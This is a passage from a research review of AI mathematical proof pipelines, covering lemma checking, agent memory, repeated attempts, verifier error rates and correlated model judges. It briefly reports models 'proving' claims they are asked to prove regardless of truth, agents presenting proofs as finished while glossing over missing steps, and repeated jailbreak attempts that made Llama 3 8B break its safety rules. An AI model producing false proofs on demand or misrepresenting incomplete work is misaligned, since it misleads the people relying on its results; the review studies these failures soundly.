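1. Four solvers write proofs. The pipeline accepts a proof if three independent gradings all give it full marks.
2. If no proof passes, another call reads the best ones and writes down the unproved claims on which they depend, together with the negation of each claim.
3. Fresh solvers, which see nothing of the original proof, try to prove each claim. Others try to prove its negation.
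4. If one side succeeds and the other fails, the pipeline adds the result to a shared list of lemmas. Otherwise it marks the claim as ambiguous.
5. Three solvers return to the original problem with this list, and a fourth starts from nothing.

Asking for proofs of both a claim and its negation guards against a model's habit of "proving" whatever it is asked to prove, which BrokenMath measures. If the model produces both proofs, the pipeline relies on neither. If it produces a proof only of the negation, the solvers have a reason to abandon the approach.

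Dang and colleagues tested this step's contribution by removing it and giving the reduced pipeline up to 2.1 million tokens per problem, as many as the full pipeline used on its hardest problem. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the reduced pipeline scored 34.3% on the 30 competition problems and the full one scored 55%, so extra computation alone does not explain the gain.

There is much less evidence that the remedy works on research problems. Momus comes from the same Princeton group and shares its name with this pipeline, but only one of its ten First Proof answers passed, according to *RMA* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026). The Momus team reports that timeouts or similar faults corrupted some of its calls, so the result is hard to interpret. The method itself is also limited, because the fresh solvers can test only claims that an earlier call has written down. If they run on the same model, they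 may misread a claim in the same way.

Paparas and colleagues conclude that a model is a poor judge of its own work. When Gemini 3.1 Pro accepts one of its own proofs on TCS-Bench, its repeated verdicts are unanimous 93.4% of the time, so asking it again is a weak check. Models from different companies can also miss the same error. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports a case in which Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found no error in a number theory manuscript over 12 rounds of review. OSVerify, a scaffold in which one agent proposes possible errors and another validates them, then found one when run with the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Liu works on OSVerify and chose the example, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens.

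### Losing track of earlier work

An agent may also find what it needs and then lose track of it. Zhao and colleagues describe agents that derive the same result twice, forget an objection, or drop an unresolved part of a proof without noting it. The proof may then read as finished although a required part is missing.

The RMA system keeps separate records of proof versions, open issues, earlier attempts, relevant literature and other material. Each issue record lists the affected claim, what is missing and whether the main result depends on it. RMA works on the most serious issues first, and among those it starts with the ones that affect the most later claims. Each model call receives only the records it needs. RMA is not allowed to declare a problem solved while a critical issue is open. A separate check looks for proofs that rely on an easier interpretation of the problem without saying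 so.

To measure the value of these records, the researchers replaced them with summaries and tested both versions of the system on 30 research problems with known solutions, keeping the model, prompts, tools and $100 limit per problem the same. Mathematicians who did not know which version had written each proof passed 25 from the full system and 16 from the version with summaries. Only the full system passed on 13 problems, and only the version with summaries passed on four, a difference that just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.049).

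A model judge also scored cruder changes to the system's memory on the same problems. The full system averaged 8.5. Keeping only the previous round's records gave 4.8, and keeping none gave 2.6. Putting all the records into every call gave 3.4, hardly better than keeping none, although the longer calls may also have lowered the score by using up resources. By these scores, choosing which records to include in each call matters about as much as storing them.

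### Missing ideas or a badly kept record

Zhao and colleagues conclude from this work that long attempts in general fail more often because the system does not keep the right information in front of the model than because the model cannot find a valid next step. Either cause could produce a pattern that First Proof's referees often saw, with routine parts worked out in great detail and the hardest step passed over as "standard arguments". An agent might write this because it has lost track of an open problem or because it has no idea how to solve it.

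Some evidence favours the first diagnosis. On the June First Proof problems, RMA passed eight out of ten, while a generic loop of criticism and revision with the same $1,850 budget passed four. Liu reports that GPT-6 Astra, even with expert guidance, failed to find a new proof of the Hartshorne conjecture in algebraic geometry, but found one in 20 hours without human help inside Pharos, a scaffold modelled on a research group. However, RMA differs from the generic loop in much more than its memory, and Liu does not control for the computation used by Astra alone and by Pharos. The memory experiment shows that damaging an agent's records makes it fail more often, but not that bad records cause most failures in agents whose memory is intact. A separate RMA run spent $3,571 on the June problems and still passed only eight, so better records and a larger budget were not enough to solve them all.

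There is also direct evidence that models miss key ideas. One referee wrote that ProofCouncil's partial answer in metric geometry had some of the ideas in the human solution but "not the most novel idea". In *Solution of Laczkovich's Lipschitz mapping problem* (2026), the author asked GPT-6 Astra for lower bounds on a certain quantity. The model did not find the bound the author already knew, but it could prove that bound when given the statement. For another result in the same paper, Astra stated and proved a lemma by itself, so it can sometimes find the missing statement.

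*TheoremBench* (2026) makes a similar comparison on a larger scale, for proofs in Lean. Giving models the intermediate results made theorems substantially easier to prove, even when each model had 64 attempts, though the gain varied a lot between models. If those attempts were independent, a record that deteriorated over many rounds cannot explain why models failed without the intermediate results.

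Researchers can separate the diagnoses by looking for the missing step in the logs of failed attempts. If the agent wrote down the key lemma and later dropped it, the problem was its record-keeping. If the lemma appears nowhere in the logs, the model probably never found it. First Proof publishes its systems' logs, so researchers could do this for the June failures.

An experiment would give stronger evidence. Researchers could restart each failed attempt in four ways, with the same model and token budget:

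| | The agent's own record | The same record, put in order by an expert |
|---|---|---|
| No hint | Is a second try enough? | Was the record the obstacle? |
| Key lemma stated without proof | Was finding the lemma the obstacle? | Do both repairs together do more than either alone? |

The expert could remove errors and sort the material but could not add mathematics, because that would introduce new ideas into the tidied record. The hint should be a lemma absent from the logs, because one the agent had already written down would only remind it of earlier work. TCS-Bench can hide or supply lemmas, so it could be used to run the experiments in the bottom row. RMA's memory experiment resembles a test of the top row.

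On present evidence, each diagnosis is right about a different kind of problem. A better record helps a lot when the model can find each step, but much less when the proof needs an idea that the model does not produce. Money is therefore better spent on memory and checks within one long attempt when the record is at fault, and on new attempts that take different routes when the idea is missing.

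## What additional parallel attempts buy

A new attempt gives a model another chance to find an idea it missed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the coverage of *k* attempts (the chance that at least one succeeds) is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

Now let each attempt cost *c*, and let the solver continue until it succeeds. It always pays for the first attempt. With probability 1 − *p* that attempt fails, and the solver is back where it began, facing the same expected cost *E*. So *E* = *c* + (1 − *p*)*E*, which gives:

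- expected cost of one success = *c*/*p*

*Cost-of-Pass* (2025) uses this ratio to compare models' value for money. A model with a tenth of another's success rate is still better value if each attempt costs less than a tenth as much. If a model never solves the problem, its cost per success is infinite, however little each attempt costs.

At $1.40 an attempt and a 10% chance of success, a success costs $14 on average. A 95% chance of at least one success requires a budget for 29 attempts, or about $41. The solver must also be able to recognise the right answer.

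### Some problems are much harder than others

Extra runs add far less than the coverage formula predicts on TCSAlgBench, the set of 398 theorems from new computer science papers. GPT-5.6 Sol, at its "max" effort setting and with up to ten rounds of criticism and revision, proved 18.8% of the theorems in one run. If every theorem had an 18.8% chance of being proved in each run, five runs would cover 1 − 0.812^5, or 64.7%, but Yang and colleagues measured 23.6%. The first run proved 75 theorems and the next four added 19, about a tenth of the gain the formula predicts.

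The formula fails because 18.8% is an average over theorems with very different chances of being proved. The model proves some of them nearly every time and most of them rarely or never, so a second run mostly proves the same theorems again.

Five runs are too few to tell how much further runs would add. The two measurements fit a model that has an 80% chance per run of proving each of 23.6% of the theorems and no chance of proving the rest, in which case more runs would add almost nothing. They fit equally well if the model always proves 17.2% of the theorems, has a 10% chance per run of proving each of another 15.5%, and never proves the others. In that case, fifty runs would prove about 33% of the theorems.

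Unequal difficulty also makes each additional success more expensive. In *The Retry Tax*, Huang (2026) gives an example in which half the tasks have a 90% chance of success and half have a 10% chance. A first attempt completes half of all tasks. Nine in ten of the failed tasks are hard ones, so retrying the failed tasks succeeds only 18% of the time. Two attempts complete 59% of the tasks, compared with 75% if every task had a 50% chance. If each attempt costs *c*, the cost per completed task rises from 2*c* to 2.54*c*. Huang proves that, with independent attempts at a constant price, allowing retries never lowers the cost per completed task and leaves it unchanged only if all tasks are equally hard.

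Huang then calculated real costs from published runs of GPT-5 in the OpenHands scaffold on 500 software repairs. Huang assumed that the agent starts from scratch after each failure and stops as soon as a repair passes the tests.

| Attempts allowed | Tasks completed | Average spending per task | Cost of each completion added by the last attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.7% | $0.42 | $0.70 |
| 2 | 66.1% | $0.61 | $3.02 |
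| 3 | 68.5% | $0.77 | $6.96 |
| 4 | 70.0% | $0.93 | $10.14 |

If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, four attempts per task would have completed 97% of the tasks. The number of attempts worth running depends on the value of a repair. Only the first two are worth their cost if a repair is worth $5, but all four are if it is worth $20.

The same reasoning applies to a single open problem, whose *p* nobody knows. Each failure makes it more likely that *p* is small. Someone who drew one task at random from Huang's example should estimate a 50% chance of success on the first attempt, 18% on the next attempt after one failure, and 11% after two.

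### Why coverage follows a power law

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) sampled up to 10,000 attempts per problem from models that are now long out of date. They measured coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one attempt. On a set of software repairs, DeepSeek-Coder-V2's coverage rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, when the best published result for a single attempt was 43%. Across many models and tasks, the logarithm of coverage was roughly *ak*^*b*, where *k* is the number of attempts and *a* and *b* are negative. Coverage therefore kept rising, but each further gain took many more attempts than the last.

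This was puzzling because the chance that all attempts fail on any one problem shrinks exponentially, which is much faster. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed the exponential decline on individual problems and traced the slower decline in the average to the hardest ones. After *k* attempts, the problems still unsolved are mostly those with a *p* of about 1/*k* or less, so the shape of the curve depends on how many problems have a very small *p*.

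If *p* is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a benchmark's problems, the share left unsolved after *k* attempts is the average of (1 − *p*)^*k*, which is 1/(*k* + 1). Ten attempts leave 9.1% of the problems unsolved, and a hundred leave 1%. If every problem had a *p* of one half, ten attempts would leave 0.1%.

More generally, if the density of problems near *p* = 0 is proportional to *p*^(*β* − 1), the unsolved share eventually falls in proportion to *k*^(−*β*). *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives a short derivation, and Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse. A small *β* means many very hard problems. Halving the unsolved share takes 2^(1/*β*) times as many attempts, or twice as many if *β* is 1 and about ten times as many if *β* is 0.3.

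The explanation also accounts for an exception. When other researchers repeatedly tried to make Llama 3 8B break its safety rules, their success rate rose faster than any power law. Every harmful request worked within the allowed number of attempts, so no group of very hard requests slowed the rise.

Researchers can use this to forecast coverage from a modest number of attempts. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) fits a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, to the number of successes on each problem and calculates coverage from it. Forecasts are weakest for problems with no successes. After a hundred failures, a problem with a *p* of one in a million looks the same as one with a *p* of zero, but only the first can be solved with more attempts. In the experiments by Brown and colleagues, the Pythia models solved none of the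 competition programming problems in 10,000 attempts per problem.

Repetition also has diminishing returns on tasks that are scored instead of marked pass or fail. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran about 100 independent agents for 12 hours on each of 12 tasks, such as speeding up programs for graphics chips, and kept the best result. The agents used Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model. Depending on the task, 20 agents achieved 60 to 94% of the improvement from 100 agents, and 50 agents achieved 81 to 100%.

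If scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten attempts is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 above and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above. Extra attempts therefore help most when scores vary a lot between attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol scored high on these tasks but varied little from run to run, so additional runs raised its best score only slightly.

### Attempts that fail alike

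Two runs of one model from the same prompt are statistically independent, because neither affects the other. They still tend to fail on the same problems, because both have the same *p* on each problem, and *p* depends heavily on the model's training. If the model has learned a wrong version of a theorem or has rarely seen a technique, every run starts with that weakness.

The value of *p* on each problem differs between models. If two models each have a 30% chance per attempt of solving each problem in one half of a set and no chance on the other half, ten attempts per problem with either model cover 48.6% of the set. Five attempts with each model cover 83.2% if they can solve opposite halves, but still 48.6% if they can solve the same half.

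In practice, different models often make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even if they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and suggests overlapping training data as one cause.

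These figures do not isolate the effect of shared training. A surprising event makes nearly every forecaster wrong in the same direction, and a tempting wrong option attracts people as well as models. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that excess agreement between models can almost disappear, depending on how much agreement the analyst expects from independent models on hard questions. Whatever the reason, switching between two models gains little if they fail on the same problems.

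Variety among agents can still help a lot. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026), two agents chosen to be as different as possible did better than 16 identical ones. The agents combined their answers by voting or debate, so the result does not measure coverage directly.

Changing the effort setting of one model also changes which problems it solves. In five runs at each setting on TCSAlgBench, GPT-5.6 Sol proved 88 theorems at "xhigh" effort and 94 at "max". The two sets had 78 theorems in common, so together they covered 104, or 26.1% of the benchmark. But that total took ten runs, and five more runs at "max" might also have added some theorems. More effort does not always lead to more proofs. In ten runs of a single call each, Claude Fable 5 proved 58 theorems at "high" effort and 45 at "xhigh", although the calls at "xhigh" produced a third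 more tokens.

Changing the prompt is the cheapest way to vary the attempts. One prompt can tell the model to argue by induction, another to look for a counterexample, and a third to start from a related theorem. Adding a much weaker model is riskier, because most of the money spent on it is wasted unless it can solve problems that the stronger one cannot. Claude Opus 4.8 covered only 18 theorems in five runs at its highest effort.

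### Splitting a problem into lemmas

Repeating a whole proof is wasteful when it has many parts. If a theorem depends on ten lemmas and a model proves each one independently with probability 1/2, an attempt gets all ten right with probability (1/2)^10, or one in 1,024. If only the complete proof can be checked, the model needs 1,024 attempts on average, or 10,240 lemma attempts.

With a perfect check on each lemma, the solver can keep the correct proofs and repeat only the failures. Each lemma then takes two attempts on average, so all ten take 20. In general, if each attempt at a lemma succeeds with probability *p*, the check reduces the expected number of lemma attempts for *n* lemmas from *n*/*p*^*n* to *n*/*p*.

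Checking each lemma separately reduces the number of attempts needed, even if the individual proofs are no better. Suppose a solver makes ten attempts at each of ten lemmas, and each attempt independently has a 50% chance of being correct. If those attempts form ten whole proofs, the chance that at least one is entirely correct is less than 1%. If the solver can check each lemma, it can combine correct proofs from different attempts, and its chance of proving all ten lemmas rises to 99%.

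*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) took this approach to an extreme with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that needs over a million moves with 20 disks. The system treated every move as a separate problem, took a vote among several model calls on each, and finished without an error. Most moves needed only the first three rounds of calls, and settling the others added a negligible number of calls. But the puzzle has a known solution method, so nobody had to discover how to split it.

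The figure of 20 attempts assumes that every lemma is true, that the ten together imply the theorem, and that the check is perfect, since a single wrong lemma that gets through spoils the proof. Splitting the theorem saves work only if the lemmas are easier to prove than the theorem, and Yang and colleagues point out that finding such lemmas is a substantial part of the discovery.

If one lemma is false, its *p* is zero and its *c*/*p* is infinite. The solver proves the other nine in 18 attempts on average and could then keep trying the tenth forever. If the lemmas are all true but do not imply the theorem, the solver can prove all ten and still not have proved the theorem, and checking the lemmas individually will not reveal the gap. It is therefore sensible to assume the lemmas and try to prove the theorem from them before trying to prove the lemmas themselves.

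Limiting the attempts at each lemma keeps a bad split from using up the budget. With a limit of ten, a split with one false lemma takes about 28 attempts. If only one split in five is correct and each of the others contains one false lemma, the solver goes through four bad splits on average and needs about 132 lemma attempts in all, still far below 10,240. The limit works this well only because a true lemma with a 50% chance of being proved on each attempt almost never fails ten times in a row. With a 5% chance, a true lemma would fail all ten attempts 60% of the time, so the solver would often abandon a correct split.

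### Fresh starts and longer attempts

An agent can spend a fixed token budget on one long attempt or on several shorter ones. Suppose the agent commits to a route early in each attempt, one attempt in four picks a route that works, and following that route to the end takes 10 million tokens. With a budget of 40 million tokens, a single long attempt succeeds 25% of the time, because extra tokens do not help on a bad route. If the budget is split into four independent attempts of 10 million tokens, at least one succeeds 68% of the time. Eight attempts of 5 million tokens never succeed, because each runs out of tokens before reaching the end of the route.

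Real tasks have minimum lengths of this kind. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared the successful runs that used the fewest tokens on software and cybersecurity tasks. An agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, and millions for one that takes an hour. No model completed a simulated cyberattack that takes an expert about 20 hours until it had at least 30 million tokens.

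*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared one long attempt with ten attempts, each a tenth as long. The table gives averages for six models, from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The ten attempts count as a success if any one succeeds.

| Test | Total tokens | One attempt | Ten attempts | Budget at which ten overtake one |
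|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |

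Splitting the budget across several attempts helps even at small budgets when a model can answer in a few thousand tokens. But when it has to use tools and build on earlier results, ten attempts match one long attempt only near the largest budget tested. Newer models gained less from splitting on all five tests. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did better with one long attempt, though with only 12 problems this could be chance.

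Longer attempts do especially well when the agent gets precise feedback. In *h1* (2026), by Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, the model edits a Lean file, sees the errors after every edit, and continues from the same file after a failed submission. On five open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, one extended attempt could cost less per success than several separate ones. Some successful attempts in the wider study ran for up to 95 hours. Lean checks each lemma and the proved ones stay in the file, so an extended attempt has much of the same advantage as in the ten-lemma example.

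Criticism from another model call can help in the same way. On TCSAlgBench, one run of GPT-5.6 Sol with ten rounds of criticism proved 18.8% of the theorems, while ten separate single-call runs together proved 13.8%. All eight GPT and Opus configurations did better with criticism. On average, their runs with criticism used less than half the output tokens of the ten separate runs, but about two and a half times the input tokens. If output tokens were priced at five times input tokens, the two approaches would cost about the same. Claude Fable 5 was the exception and did better with ten separate runs.

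On tasks where the agent tries to improve a score, long attempts tend to stall. When Wang and colleagues doubled the length of a session on a machine-learning task from 6 to 12 hours, the average score rose only from 52.0 to 52.7 out of 100. The same computation can run twice as many 6-hour sessions as 12-hour ones. They estimate that, at the budget they considered, the longer sessions would have been the better choice only if they had raised the average by about 3.4 points.

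In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) looked for the point at which starting afresh becomes a better use of tokens than continuing a session. They used Elo ratings, a scale from chess on which a lead of 400 points means winning ten times as often as losing. The best of ten independent attempts beats a single further attempt ten times out of eleven, so independent attempts gain 400 points for every tenfold increase in budget. In single sessions of up to 100 million tokens, several agents gained points faster than this at first. When the 14 tasks were pooled, all four agents were gaining points more slowly than this by the largest budgets, possibly because an agent settles on an approach early and then only refines it.

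The researchers tested the idea on a puzzle about packing shapes. A single session of Kimi K2.7 fell below the 400-point rate after 38 million tokens, which suggests splitting a budget of 100 million tokens into two or three sessions. The researchers predicted that three would do best, and it did best of the six splits they tried. Three sessions beat one long session by 264 points, equivalent to winning 82% of comparisons, and ten short sessions by 355 points. However, the researchers first had to run several full-length sessions on the same puzzle to find where the rate fell below the threshold, and the average for similar tasks did not predict it. That point can't be measured for an open theorem where every attempt has simply failed, because there are no scores to measure it from.

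## Checking candidates and choosing between them

Fifty attempts at a theorem may well include a correct proof, but the proof is of little use if the solver cannot distinguish it from the failed attempts. How much a verifier helps depends on its error rates and on how rare correct candidates are.

Suppose 5% of candidates are right, and a verifier passes 90% of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 candidates, 50 are right and 950 are wrong. On average the verifier passes 45 right candidates and 47.5 wrong ones, so only 48.6% of the candidates it accepts are right. In general, if a share *p* of candidates is right, the verifier passes a share *t* of the right ones, and its false acceptance rate is *f*:

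- share of accepted candidates that are right = *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The false acceptance rate matters most here because wrong candidates are so common. Accepting every right candidate instead of 90% of them would raise the share of accepted candidates that are right to only 51.3%, while halving the false acceptance rate would raise it to 65.5%.

A second check of the same quality helps much more. If the solver keeps only candidates that pass both checks, and the checks err independently, an average of 40.5 right and 2.4 wrong candidates remain, so 94.5% are right. But the two checks together reject 19% of the right candidates, instead of the 10% that one check rejects.

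### Checks with the same blind spots

That gain disappears if the second check makes the same mistakes as the first. If the second check passes half of the wrong candidates that passed the first, 63% of the candidates that pass both are correct.

Model judges share many mistakes. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) analysed published verdicts from eight model judges on 11,015 wrong answers to competition mathematics problems. A third of those answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Taking the majority verdict of nine judge calls instead of a single call raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, and of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. Extra votes lower the share of accepted answers that are right exactly when they increase false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones, as they did here. On graduate-level science questions, the majority of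 nine accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers than a single call did.

Statisticians express this overlap as an effective number of judges. If the errors of *n* judges have an average correlation of *r*, the judges give about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than five. The overlap was greater among the most accurate leading models, including models from different companies. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that another panel of nine is worth 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

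After a model has read a proof, a different kind of check, such as testing a lemma numerically, is more likely to be worth the compute than having a similar model read the proof again.

### False acceptances in a chain of lemmas

A solver that has a 50% chance of proving each of ten lemmas per attempt needs 20 attempts on average if the check on each lemma is perfect. If the check passes every right proof but also 10% of the wrong ones, it accepts an average of 50 right proofs and 5 wrong ones per 100 attempts at a lemma. An accepted proof is then right with probability 50/55, or 0.909, and all ten are right with probability 0.909^10, or 0.39. The solver finishes after about 18 attempts on average instead of 20, because it stops working on a lemma when the check accepts a wrong proof.

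The same arithmetic applies to false lemmas. If half of the lemmas an agent proposes are false, and the check passes 10% of those and all of the true ones, each accepted lemma is true with probability 0.909.

Harder lemmas make the full proof much less likely to be right. If only 5% of attempts are right, an accepted proof of a lemma is right 34.5% of the time, and the chance that all ten are right is about 1 in 42,000. A stricter check helps. With a 50% success rate per attempt and a false acceptance rate of 1%, all ten proofs are right 90.5% of the time. At that success rate, the chance that *n* accepted lemma proofs are all right is roughly e^(−*nf*) when the false acceptance rate *f* is small, so a proof with twice as many lemmas needs a check with half the false acceptance rate to be equally reliable.

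### Why more attempts stop helping

Suppose the solver makes *k* attempts and submits one at random from those the verifier accepts. Its chance of being right can never exceed the share of accepted candidates that are right. Iyengar gives the exact formula, in which *s* = *pt* + (1 − *p*)*f* is the chance that the verifier accepts a candidate:

- chance of submitting a right candidate = (*pt* / *s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*)

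For the verifier in the first example, this gives:

| Attempts | Coverage | Right candidate submitted, one check | Right candidate submitted, two independent checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 4.5% | 4.1% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 30.2% | 33.5% |
| 50 | 92.3% | 48.3% | 83.9% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 48.6% | 93.3% |

With one check, increasing the number of attempts from 50 to 100 adds less than half a percentage point, while adding a second, independent check at 50 attempts adds 36 points.

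Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed such a ceiling with programs written by the models of that time. They accepted programs that passed a small set of tests, then ran a much larger set to see which were correct. In many cases, even unlimited attempts by a weak model could not match one attempt by a strong model. When they also subtracted points for submitting a wrong program, the best number of attempts was often below ten and sometimes zero.

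Iyengar reanalysed this data and found that stronger models' wrong programs are harder to catch. The short tests accepted 31% of GPT-4o's wrong programs but only 1.5% of those from the much weaker Vicuna-7B. Both models are old, but the pattern held across 17 models. A false acceptance rate measured on one solver's mistakes may therefore be too low for a stronger one.

The ceiling is lowest on the hardest problems, where repeated attempts seem most attractive. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) shows that the more attempts a model needs to produce an accepted answer, the more likely that answer is to be wrong. If one candidate in 1,000 is right, the verifier in the first example accepts about 5.1% of candidates, and only 1.8% of those are right. If none are right, it still accepts 5%. So a few acceptances among a hundred attempts at an open problem are almost no evidence that it has been solved.

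Checking can reduce the number of problems solved when there is only one candidate. In Iyengar's data on software repairs, an agent's single attempt was right 32.5% of the time. Discarding repairs that a model judge scored below 0.5 cut this to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct repairs and the agent had nothing else to submit. Such a filter helps only if a wrong answer is worse than no answer.

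### Majority votes

When attempts end in a number or another short answer, the solver can submit the most common one. This works even when most attempts are wrong, as long as the wrong answers are scattered. But if a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, a vote among a thousand attempts will almost always pick that wrong answer, which makes voting less reliable than a single attempt.

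In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) examined 256 answers from a very small model, Llama 3.2 1B, to each of 500 competition problems. At least one answer was right on 88% of the problems, but voting chose the right answer on only 45%, and voting over more than 64 answers hardly improved that result. More than half of the problems that voting got right were ones the model usually got wrong.

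Voting is less useful for proofs, since two correct proofs rarely have the same text. Agents can vote on whether a statement is true, but a majority for "true" does not identify a valid proof.

### Model graders and human experts

The usual check for a proof written in ordinary language is a model call that reads it and looks for errors. The best recent comparison with experts on research-level work comes from the Ramanujan Challenge, a set of ten number theory problems that was open to entries in July and August 2026 and received 228 submissions with 4,802 pages of proofs. In *Ramanujan Challenge Results*, Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) had three of the cheaper current models, Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, sort proofs into correct, partial and seriously flawed. The models agreed with the experts on 66.2% of verdicts, compared with the 39.4% they would have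 achieved by always giving the experts' most common verdict.

In 7.1% of all verdicts, a model passed a proof that the experts had not judged fully correct. The false acceptance rate is higher, because it counts only verdicts on proofs that were not fully correct. No single expert verdict covered more than 39.4% of the proofs, so between 61% and 79% of them were not fully correct. This implies a false acceptance rate of 9 to 12%, about the same as in the ten-lemma example.

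Sorani and colleagues also tried a longer procedure. Separate calls summarised the proof and its supporting code and listed problems in each, then another call compared the two summaries before the grader gave its verdict. This reduced the false acceptance rate to 6–8%, by the same calculation. But the graders also rejected more correct proofs, and their agreement with the experts fell to 63.3%. The experts had used AI summaries and OpenAI's Codex agent in their own reviews, so their verdicts were not fully independent of the tools under test.

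Competition proofs are also still hard to grade. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), Ospanov, Feng and colleagues planted errors in solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and asked 20 models to score each one from 0 to 7. No model agreed with the experts as closely as two experts agreed with each other, which was 0.76 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. However, the test has only 48 solutions to six problems. In *GTBench* (2026), which covers graph theory, a model judge agreed with experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, although it seemed to miss subtle definition errors in long proofs.

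For TCSAlgBench, Yang and colleagues check each proof with three calls to GPT-5.5 and accept it if at least two pass it. An earlier step checks whether each result cited in the proof matches its source, which guards against the misquoted and invented theorems seen in First Proof. One of the researchers reviewed ten accepted proofs and found them all correct. That is encouraging, but even if a quarter of accepted proofs were wrong, a sample of ten would contain no errors about 6% of the time.

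The TCS-Bench verifier's task is easier because it can compare each candidate with the published proof. It was over 90% accurate on a test of 50 correct and 50 incorrect proofs, but Paparas and colleagues had tuned its prompt on this grading task, so the figure may be somewhat high. The even split also makes a verifier look more useful than it would be in a search where few candidates are correct. If a verifier correctly classifies 90% of correct proofs and 90% of incorrect ones, then 90% of the proofs it accepts are correct when half the candidates are correct, but only 32% are when 5% of the candidates are correct.

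### Checking a proof in separate modules

A long proof can hide an error simply because a grader has to keep many pages of definitions and claims in view at once. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, break the proof into small parts before checking it:

1. A model rewrites the proof as a set of modules. Each module states its assumptions, its conclusion and the argument between them, all in ordinary language.
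2. A dependency graph shows which modules use which conclusions. It must have no loops, since a loop would mean circular reasoning.
3. A separate call checks each module. It takes the conclusions of earlier modules as given, but has to confirm that their assumptions hold where the proof uses them.
4. Another call decides which of the reported errors are serious enough to reject the proof.

In one example from an Olympiad problem, an early module shows that a set cannot contain both *d* and −*d*. A later lemma uses this result as if it meant that all nonzero members of the set have the same sign, but the set could contain 2 and −3. The error is easy to spot when the checker is given the lemma alongside the exact statement it relies on.

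Barkallah and colleagues tested the method with GPT-5.5 on 16 proofs from First Proof's June round, in which referees had identified 24 errors. One run of the method found 66% of the errors, compared with 54% for a model that read the whole proof. About three-quarters of the errors reported by each method were real. Repeating the module checks and keeping every reported error raised the share found to 71%, while repeating the whole-proof reading added almost nothing. A verifier needs to find only one serious error to reject a proof, so it can reject more than 71% of flawed proofs. But the test included only three correct proofs, too few to show how often the method rejects correct ones.

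Full papers are harder to check. The researchers collected 100 mathematics papers whose authors later corrected an error. With GPT-5.4 mini, both methods missed roughly 40% of the 109 known errors after eight runs, though checking by modules found more than the other method. Both also reported several other errors per paper, some of which may be real mistakes that the authors didn't disclose.

The call that rewrites a proof into modules may repair a faulty step or change its meaning without flagging the change, so the checks then apply to a different proof. An optional step compares the rewritten proof with the original and corrects discrepancies. For the First Proof test, the researchers also added a check that the proof's main theorem matches the assigned problem.

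### Running code

Some claims are easy to test with a program. The Ramanujan Challenge asks for proofs of explicit formulas for constants such as π, so a computer can evaluate both sides to many digits. If the values differ, the formula is false. If they match, the formula is probably true, but the proof may still be wrong. Sorani and colleagues say such numerical checks justify less confidence than computer algebra, which justifies less than Lean.

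A program may also run without errors but fail to check what the proof needs. When the three model graders judged the code submitted with the proofs, they agreed with the experts 54.2% of the time, the same rate they would have reached by always giving the most common verdict. The longer procedure raised agreement to 63.3%.

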